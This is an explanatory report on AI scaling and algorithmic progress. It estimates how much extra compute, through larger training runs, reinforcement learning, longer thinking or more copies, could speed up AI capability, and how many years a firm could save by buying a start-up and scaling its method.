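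Most of the missing gain appears only when training runs are large. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time and keep a running summary. Their successors, transformers, can directly compare every part of a passage with every earlier part. The LSTM in the experiments needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

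A scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error is A/C^a for the old method and B/C^b for the new one, where C is now training compute. If b is larger than a, the new method's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the new method reduces compute:

saving = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

With made-up values of 0.08 for a and 0.10 for b, the saving is proportional to C^0.2. A developer that increases its compute 100,000-fold then gets ten times the saving from the same innovation.

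Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they took as the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. Better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from, which also matters more in larger runs, contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate but much closer to it than 76.

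The researchers extrapolated far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress when the researchers made the difference between the curves 25% larger or smaller. But their work stops at 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer.

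A single yearly rate of progress is misleading because the gains depend on scale. If developers keep building larger transformers of the same design, progress relative to an LSTM can continue at 63% a year even if nobody discovers anything new. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models show no progress after the initial gain from that design. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the innovations gave perhaps a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues expect from better hardware.

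A start-up may own a method whose full value would appear only in a much larger training run, so a buyer with more chips could gain more than the chips alone would bring. But the buyer could not identify such a method from a small-scale test, and most of the innovations in these experiments worked about equally well at every scale tested.

### Better data and recent progress

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly available training recipe and a public collection of text for each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

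Changing both together gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. The yearly gain was 1.57 times, far below sixfold. Patel and Han think that their models were too small to benefit from many recent changes, and that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They add that new recipes may have been useful mainly because they made very large training runs possible, since early ones tended to break down.

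The distinction affects how much further AI software can improve. Most of the newer data collections were better selections from the same scrapes of the web, and developers can make only limited gains by selecting repeatedly from a fixed supply. They can also generate artificial data, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

Evidence from the leading developers suggests that recent progress has been faster than these small experiments indicate. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared.

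Kaplan also said that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. If so, calculations like that of Ho and colleagues may attribute too much progress to compute and too little to better methods. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

In late 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed to the faster fall. A model can also improve faster at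 predicting code than at other work.

Scale-dependence may also distort recent measurements less than it distorts long historical ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months. Training runs do not grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from running an old innovation at a larger scale. Davidson has asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

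### How efficiently a machine could learn

The rate of progress is weak evidence of where it will end. The human brain is one comparison, because people learn a great deal from modest experience and energy. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. The Claude models that Kaplan described may have used up to 100 times as much.

People use data far more efficiently than AI models do. Someone who read 300 words a minute without sleeping would get through about five billion words in 30 years, whereas Patel and Han describe training data of hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The comparison makes the models look a little less efficient than they are, because they learn far more facts and languages than any person does. It also leaves out everything people learn by seeing and acting.

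In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to estimate the limit. They interviewed people about ways a machine could learn more efficiently than the brain, asked how large each gain might be, and had reviewers check the results. Their main estimate is that the limit is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain.

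At the high end, they had seven gains to combine:

| Gain | Orders of magnitude | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5 | 100,000 |
| Next largest | 2.5 | about 300 |
| Third | 2 | 100 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | about 30 |
| Three others | 1 each | 10 each |

These add up to 14 orders of magnitude. The original text gave 12, and Davidson corrected the sum after a reader noticed the error. Even 14 may be too low, because the range stated for the tenfold data gain was "at least 3-10".

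The authors nevertheless reduced the high end from 14 to 10, partly because 14 seemed extreme and partly to avoid double counting. Two interviewees can describe the same improvement in different words, and a machine that already has one improvement may gain less from another. The experiments by Gundlach's team show that this is a real problem, since innovations that seemed to be worth 21.7 together were worth only 7.9. But the authors cut the four orders of magnitude by judgement, without measuring how far the gains overlap.

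Davidson acknowledged that the estimates are especially speculative and that the true uncertainty is wider than the range he used. He worried that the estimated gains are much larger than any in the historical record. The best-supported example he knew of was a hundredfold drop over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The reader answered that the cost of transistors fell by a factor of about 100 million between 1969 and 2005. Davidson agreed this was a good example but noted that early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had more room to improve.

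The reader's other point, which seems more important, is that the historical figures measure how much less compute a new method needs to match an old level of performance, whereas the argument for large gains is about how much more a new method can achieve with the same compute. Reductions in compute are likely to run out sooner, because any learner has to do some computation to take in what it learns.

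Thirty years of human learning takes the brain roughly 10^24 FLOP, so a learner 14 orders of magnitude more efficient would need only 10^10. If a person's knowledge fills 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised upper limit, that learner would have one operation for every 80 bits, which is hardly enough to copy the information. With a gain of 10 orders of magnitude, it would have about 125 operations per bit, which is at least conceivable. This problem doesn't arise if the machine uses the full 10^24 FLOP and the gain takes the form of abilities that the brain could never reach.

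If AI software improved sixfold a year, it would take about five years to gain 4 orders of magnitude and 13 years to gain 10, counting from when AI first learned as efficiently as people do. The distance to the limit therefore affects where progress ends more than what happens within a single year.

Davidson found something similar in his simulation, which assumes that AI systems take over the research. When he raised the high end from 10 to 16, the chance of more than three years of progress within one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose from about 15% to roughly 25%.

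### Faster algorithms for old problems

AI systems have recently improved on methods that experts had studied for decades. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its component frequencies. Since 1965, engineers have computed it with a method that takes about n log n steps for n measurements. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The same algorithms also speed up the multiplication of very large whole numbers, where most specialists had believed n log n was the best possible.

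On November 24, OpenAI settled how few operations a Fourier transform needs in the standard mathematical model of such calculations. Andreas Maier (December 2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that the minimum for n data points is about n times the square root of log n.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false values to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Theorists widely assumed that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the assumption by finding a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central idea with no human input.

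These discoveries weaken the argument that large software gains are unlikely because experts would already have found any much better method. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Fourier transform without finding the best possible way to compute it. The transformer dates only from 2017, and developers still choose many details of training by trial and error, so there is little reason to assume that it is the best possible method.

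They do not show that the missing improvements are large in practice. Mathematicians describe an algorithm by its asymptotic bound, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and ignores constant factors. For about a million measurements, log n (in base 2) is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best possible method would be only about 4.5 times faster than the old one, even if each of its steps took no longer.

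If the new method had a constant ten times as large, it would be slower on every problem that anyone could run. It would be faster only when the square root of log n exceeded ten, which means more than 2^100, or about 10^30, measurements. No computer could store that many. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data through memory, which a count of arithmetic steps doesn't include.

A better bound for 3-SAT can be just as far from practical use. An algorithm that takes 2^(20n/log n) steps for n variables would be asymptotically faster than brute force, which tries every combination and takes 2^n steps. But it would overtake brute force only at about a million variables, where both would need around 2^1,000,000 steps. Existing programs already solve many large 3-SAT problems from industry by exploiting regularities that the worst-case bound doesn't reflect.

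Even a practical improvement to either algorithm would do little for AI directly, because training and running a model mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers.

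## How added compute turns into capability

Extra compute usually makes AI systems better, but each tenfold increase tends to bring only about as much improvement as the last. An owner who gets more chips can use them to train a larger model, let an existing model think longer about each problem, run more copies of it, or run more research experiments. Longer thinking and extra copies can help as soon as the chips are running. A new training run takes weeks or months, and experiments help only if they lead to a better method.

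### A larger training run

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Its predictions improve with compute roughly according to this scaling law:

L(C) = L0 + aC^(-b)

L is the average prediction error and C is the training compute. L0 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word that someone will write. The rest, aC^(-b), is the error that more compute can reduce. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

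If b is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error by 1000^(-0.05), or about 0.71, which cuts it by 29%. Each tenfold increase cuts it by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted the best-known early law of this kind in 2020. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that their law made improvement predictable but also implied diminishing returns, because each additional unit of compute reduces error by less. Kaplan's team recommended using extra compute mainly for larger models, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same pace, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts.

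Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data. A buyer that gives a start-up 100 times the compute would therefore want it to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. That much data may be hard to find. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They think more advanced systems might generate good data of their own.

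### Why a small fall in error can bring new abilities

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how small improvements can add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

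A model that gets 90% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task with 69 steps, and at 99.9%, one with almost 700. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but could allow a model that had only managed short chores to complete whole projects.

When accuracy is high, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. If a thousandfold increase in compute cut prediction error by 29% and mistakes on a task also fell by 29%, H would rise by only about 41%. But mistakes on a task need not fall in proportion to prediction error. Prediction error is averaged over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular task, so a small fall in the average could hide a large improvement on the few that matter for that task.

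Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks by giving them a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those that answered without thinking fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

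The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple in assuming that p stays constant and that a model never corrects itself. Models made more mistakes after the researchers put wrong answers into their earlier turns, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, a version that reasons first, completed more than 100.

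### Why it may not

Lower prediction error does not improve every ability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others it got worse, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure prediction error could even reverse which of two sets of training data looked better.

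This makes new abilities harder to predict, but they may still appear, since sudden improvement is one of the irregular patterns. Some of the irregularity may come from comparing models trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that prediction error corresponds to ability, even across different model designs, when the training data are the same.

### Training by trial and error

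After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, which often include reinforcement learning, have started to use as much compute as pre-training, or more.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the results follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

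R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R0 is its starting value and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 1, a value chosen for illustration, a model has made 1% of its possible gain after using a hundredth of Cmid, 50% at Cmid and 99% at 100 times Cmid. Another hundredfold increase adds less than 1%. A buyer's extra compute could therefore greatly improve a model that had barely begun this kind of training but do almost nothing for one near its ceiling.

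Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curve, no amount of compute would have brought the less precise version to 61%.

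Several results from 2026 show steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute, with no limit reached so far. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for the company's model, and Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning to sustain such gains over thousands of steps. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports that trained agents' ratings rose in the same way, and that the trend could predict results with up to 100 times more compute.

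The two patterns are compatible because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a straight line in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because most of their runs ended long before the curve would have flattened.

In one study, researchers pre-trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them to solve chess puzzles. Models with lower error after pre-training solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. For the smallest model, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A developer with a large new supply of chips would thus do best to expand both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

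Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence of both. In mathematics, training usually made their models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the models then solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than before. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Training tended to widen the range of problems a model could solve where the original model had rarely succeeded.

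### Longer thinking

An owner can also use extra chips to let a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six leading models much larger token limits than usual on five tests:

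| Test | Subject | Usual limit | New limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

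The gains on the computer and software tests were small partly because their limits less than doubled. HealthBench is clearer evidence that more thinking can stop helping, since its limit rose 625-fold. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

The figures probably overstate the performance an ordinary user would get. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task, and on most tests they got credit if any answer was correct, even if they later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests.

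Newer models made better use of long thinking. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger thinking limits. A better training run can therefore increase the value of thinking compute, though not on every task. *FutureSim* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 forecast world events at five levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose with effort at first, but the highest level did no better than the one below it.

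### Exchanging training for thinking

The clearest measurement of how one kind of compute can replace the other comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because he could make it harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. The models varied in size and training length, and training them all took only about 500 GPU-hours.

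Jones saved 2,800 versions of the models at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. He used the results to calculate Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. He set the scale by playing the best models against a program that plays Hex perfectly on these boards.

In the board game Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's rating by about 500 Elo points, over the range between random and perfect play. A model with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same win rate would result if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones suggested that playing Hex might amount to choosing the best strategy from a pool whose size depends on compute, but he allowed that the match might be a coincidence.

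He then varied how many positions a model examined before each move, from 1 to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a model could play equally well using about 15 times less compute during play. A hundredfold increase in playing compute improved play about as much as a fiftyfold increase in training compute. An owner with many spare chips could get most of the benefit of a far larger training run immediately.

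Thinking uses compute on every move, however, while training uses it only once. Longer thinking therefore takes less compute overall for a few important games, and more training takes less for millions of ordinary ones. Jones was surprised that thinking could replace so much training. He reasoned that a player that thinks longer has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare it for every position.

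The exchange rate may be quite different outside Jones's experiments. It holds only over the range that Jones tested, and no amount of compute can improve on perfect play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar returns to training compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, but these differed from the returns in Jones's data. Hex, like Go, is also much simpler to simulate and score than most real problems.

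### More copies at once

A rule of thumb shows how many copies of a finished model its training cluster can run. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. A prediction takes 2 of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4. Running the finished model takes only the 2. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

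tokens generated in the same time = 6ND / 2N = 3D

Suppose a cluster spends 100 days training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. In the next 100 days, the same cluster can use the model to generate 30 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 million a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 70,000 copies at once. A buyer with 100 times as many chips could run about 7 million.

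The calculation assumes that the whole cluster switches from training to running the model, and that its chips work as efficiently as before. In practice, chips are often less efficient when they generate text one token at a time, because they sit idle while data is read from memory. The estimate also leaves out the work of comparing each token with a long text before it. It covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate the answers it learns from.

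How much the copies achieve depends on whether people can divide the work and check the results. Before its extra training, the model that Cheng and colleagues tested on BoxNet solved 3.8% of puzzles on one attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. A thousand times the compute solved only nine times as many puzzles because the model had almost no chance of solving most of them. With a 3.8% chance on every attempt at every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them. Someone also has to recognise the one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones.

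Copies that cooperate may do better than copies that each attempt the same task separately. Meta found that several agents working together on a problem gave better results than one agent thinking longer, and took about as long. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed amount of compute among separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and least well on tasks where a model has to build on its own earlier actions. If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of copies cannot finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy.

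Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies of a model does not make any single copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might be far more capable than one. Human groups benefit from their members' different skills, but it is unknown whether copies of the same model can benefit in a similar way.

### Advantages of digital minds that grow with compute

Running copies is one of six advantages over biological intelligence that Genewein and colleagues expect to grow with more or faster compute:

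| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models can take in several books within seconds |
| Internal processing speed | An AI can think in quicker steps or do more thinking in parallel |
| Working memory and memorisation | An AI can keep far more in mind than a person and memorise much of the internet |
| Substrate independence | An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running |
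| Lossless replication | An owner can copy an AI together with its memories, and pause or restore it at will |
| Sharing of experience | Copies can exchange recordings of what they have done, or the raw adjustments that learning produces |

Faster chips directly increase processing speed, but a program can move to another computer or make a perfect copy of itself even on slow hardware. In those cases, extra compute mainly lets more copies run and share what they learn faster. Genewein and colleagues add that a system may not learn to make good decisions just by seeing a recording of another system's decisions.

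Neil Lawrence has suggested that the speed at which machines take in information may also be a disadvantage. People can exchange information only slowly, so they have to form deep, simplified models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in everything quickly may never need to develop such models. Language models learn many human ideas from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

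### More research experiments

Developers also use compute to look for better methods, and they need much less of it when small tests can predict the results of large ones. Jones, for example, used the results of models playing on small Hex boards to predict how much compute larger boards would require, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more board sizes.

Small tests can also mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning method that looks better with little compute can fall behind with more. They could often detect this by fitting the S-shaped curve to the early part of a run, but individual experiments still took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the whole study took more than 400,000. That total is more than five months of computing capacity for a start-up with 100 chips, but about four hours for a firm with 100,000.

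The firm could not finish the study in four hours, because the steps of each training run have to happen in order. It would more likely run hundreds of experiments at once, or test its ideas at larger scales. Ten times as many experiments would not necessarily produce ten times as many discoveries, since researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first. If AI systems took over some of the research, their discoveries could speed up further research, but the systems would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

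### Diminishing returns

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of compute and performance in five fields. In each one, exponential growth in compute went with roughly linear improvement:

| Field | Change with each tenfold increase in compute | Variation in performance that compute explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
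| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In chess, if each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each extra move takes ten times as much compute. Weather forecasting has a similar problem, since doubling a model's resolution takes about eight times the calculation.

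The evidence is weaker in some fields than in others. The protein result depends on only five programs. The oil result comes from one company, after the researchers excluded three others because of sparse or unreliable data. The oil trend also can't continue for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

Software also improved over the decades in which computers got faster, so the estimates may credit compute with some gains that came from software. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to compete with him. But Deep Blue's designers separately estimated that ten times the speed was worth 200 Elo points, not far from 242.

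The philosopher David Thorstad uses these results as one of several arguments against very rapid growth in machine intelligence. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. A critic commenting on the summary replied that economic growth can accelerate despite strongly diminishing returns if AI can do most work and its output can pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad considers diminishing returns a reason for doubt, not a decisive obstacle.

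Thorstad's comparison is hard to assess because whether returns look small depends on the unit used to measure intelligence. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about four. The same chess results could therefore count as linear growth in rating or exponential growth in the odds of winning. A forecasting improvement of a third of a degree is harder to present as dramatic, although even small gains in forecasting can be worth a lot of money.

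Even with linear returns, a sudden increase in compute can save many years. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, 100 times the compute would have added 484 points at once, or about 13 years of progress. The Deep Blue team's lower estimate gives almost 11 years. Chess programs could use faster hardware immediately, but a language model might first need more data, another training run or a method with a higher ceiling.

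## How buying a start-up and adding compute could save years

A large firm that buys a start-up and gives its method 1,000 times as much compute could save about 3, 5 or 17 years, depending on how fast compute would have grown without the purchase. The 17-year figure applies only if nobody would have spent more on the method in the meantime. All three figures depend on the method needing only more compute and the buyer having chips to spare.

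### From the purchase to a tested system

Suppose a 20-person start-up has developed a new learning method. Using 1,000 chips, it has trained a small system that learns unfamiliar tasks faster than any other system of its size but is still too weak to sell. A large firm buys the start-up and moves the code to a site with a million chips, where engineers get it running, then train and test a much larger version. If the method keeps improving with scale, the new system may, without any new ideas after the purchase, do things that outsiders had thought were many years away.

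Large firms do buy teams this small. In May 2026, Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a maker of AI models for robots with around 20 employees, according to eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta* reports that the start-up had concluded it needed more infrastructure than an independent start-up could assemble.

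How long the whole process takes depends mainly on whether the buyer already has the hardware:

| Step | With the firm's existing chips | With new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the purchase | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Get chips and power | 0 to 3 months | Up to 2 years for a new site, 2 to 3 years for a new chip design |
| Move and debug the code | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Train the large version | 2 weeks to 3 months | 2 weeks to 3 months |
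| Test it | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Total | About 4 to 15 months | Up to 3 or 4 years |

The times for the purchase, debugging and testing are assumptions, but some evidence supports the other times. In a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives in May 2026, former Google researcher Andrew Dai said that Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run in 2024. A newly bought team might therefore wait three months for another run to finish and then need three months for its own. The two-week minimum is Steven Byrnes's prediction for an unusually efficient method.

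Builders can put up a large computing site in under two years, but designing and deploying a new chip takes longer. The finance site Fintool reports that, according to Google's Amin Vahdat, the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, take two to three years to go from design to large-scale deployment. Google therefore has to guess years ahead what kind of AI its chips will run, and they may suit a start-up's very different method badly.

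Debugging takes time partly because failures that are rare on a small cluster become frequent on a large one. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a team with 1,000 chips would lose one about every two days, and a team with a million would lose one about every two and a half minutes. A program running on all million chips would never finish unless it could carry on without the broken ones or restart from a recent copy of its work. MIRI acknowledges that connecting ten times as many GPUs is "sometimes not literally trivial".

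The process can fit within a year, then, but only if the buyer already owns suitable chips and most steps go well.

### Calculating the years saved

Let C be the compute that the start-up can use today, and suppose it would grow by a factor of g each year without a purchase. After T years it would be C × g^T. The buyer provides k × C at once. The number of years that ordinary growth would have taken to provide the same amount follows from setting the two equal:

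g^T = k

T = ln k / ln g

The result depends heavily on g. If compute grows only because chips get cheaper, g is about 1.5. Rising spending raises it to about 4, and better algorithms raise the growth of effective compute to about 10.

| Increase in compute (k) | Years saved if g = 1.5 | If g = 4 | If g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 3 |
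| 10,000 | 22.7 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.1 | 10.0 | 6 |

Each further tenfold increase saves the same number of years, because growth is exponential. The buyer's own delays reduce the saving. If the purchase, training and testing take a year, a thousandfold increase at g = 4 saves four years. A tenfold increase at g = 10 saves nothing, because the start-up's method would have had the same effective compute a year later anyway.

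Compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so k can be larger than the increase in chips. A start-up that could afford to run 1,000 chips for a week might, after the purchase, run a million for ten weeks. k is then 10,000, although the number of chips has grown only a thousandfold. The benefit of the extra compute can also be greater than a factor of k if the method's advantage grows with scale.

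### How fast compute is growing

The three values of g match current estimates. According to Genewein and colleagues, compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last ten years. The product is 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs. Multiplying this by a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives 11.25, which they round down to 10.

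They warn that each factor is uncertain, and that the true total could be much larger or smaller. With the sixfold estimate for algorithms from Ho's team, the total would be 22.5, and a thousandfold increase in compute would save only 2.2 years. The record for computing power at a single site is growing more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same increase would save 5.8 years.

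The compute used to train the best models may grow more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4, mostly in 2022, with about 2×10^25 FLOP. If that had grown fourfold a year for four years, it would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP. But some of the leading Claude models of 2026 that Kaplan described took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most about five times as much as GPT-4, or growth of at most about 1.5-fold a year.

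Existing sites could support much larger training runs. With about 1.5×10^21 useful FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could do more than 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, over 100 times as much as those Claude models used. An owner who thought a new method was promising enough could therefore train a system on an unusually large scale without building a new site. But most such chips are already being used for other work, such as answering users' requests and testing researchers' ideas.

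The formula can also be used to work out how much more a buyer pays to get a result sooner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, even if spending stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A firm that buys the compute now would pay about 4,000 times as much to have the result six years sooner, which may be worthwhile if the result is a very capable general-purpose AI.

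### When a forecast of decades could shrink to a year

If compute grows fourfold a year, saving 20 years would take about a trillion times as much compute. No buyer could provide that, since even moving from a single H100 to the whole of Colossus 2 would give a start-up only about 1.5 million times as much. At 1.5-fold growth a year, 3,300 times as much would be enough. A purchase can therefore turn a forecast of decades into a wait of about a year only if the forecaster expected slow growth, the buyer provides a very large increase in compute, and compute is the only thing missing.

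A purchase can seem to save more time than it does if the original forecast was too slow. Suppose a method needs 1,000 times as much compute, and a forecaster who counts only cheaper chips predicts a wait of 17 years. If investors were already likely to raise spending 2.5-fold a year, the forecast should have been about five years. Buying the start-up would still save up to five years, but the other 12 years were an error in the forecast.

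For a neglected method, the figure of 1.5 may be right. An academic group with a flat budget gains compute almost only because chips get cheaper, so a rich buyer could give it compute it would otherwise have waited 17 years for. But neglect also makes a purchase less likely, because the buyer has to recognise the method's value and commit a huge cluster to it before its early results attract other investors.

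It is also unclear how much more compute a promising system would need to become a general one. A report for Open Philanthropy compared an AI that can readily do 20% of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value, with one that can do nearly all of them. Its best guess, with great uncertainty, was that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that increase would take four years. A buyer with 100 times the start-up's compute would save two of those years but would still need another 100-fold increase.

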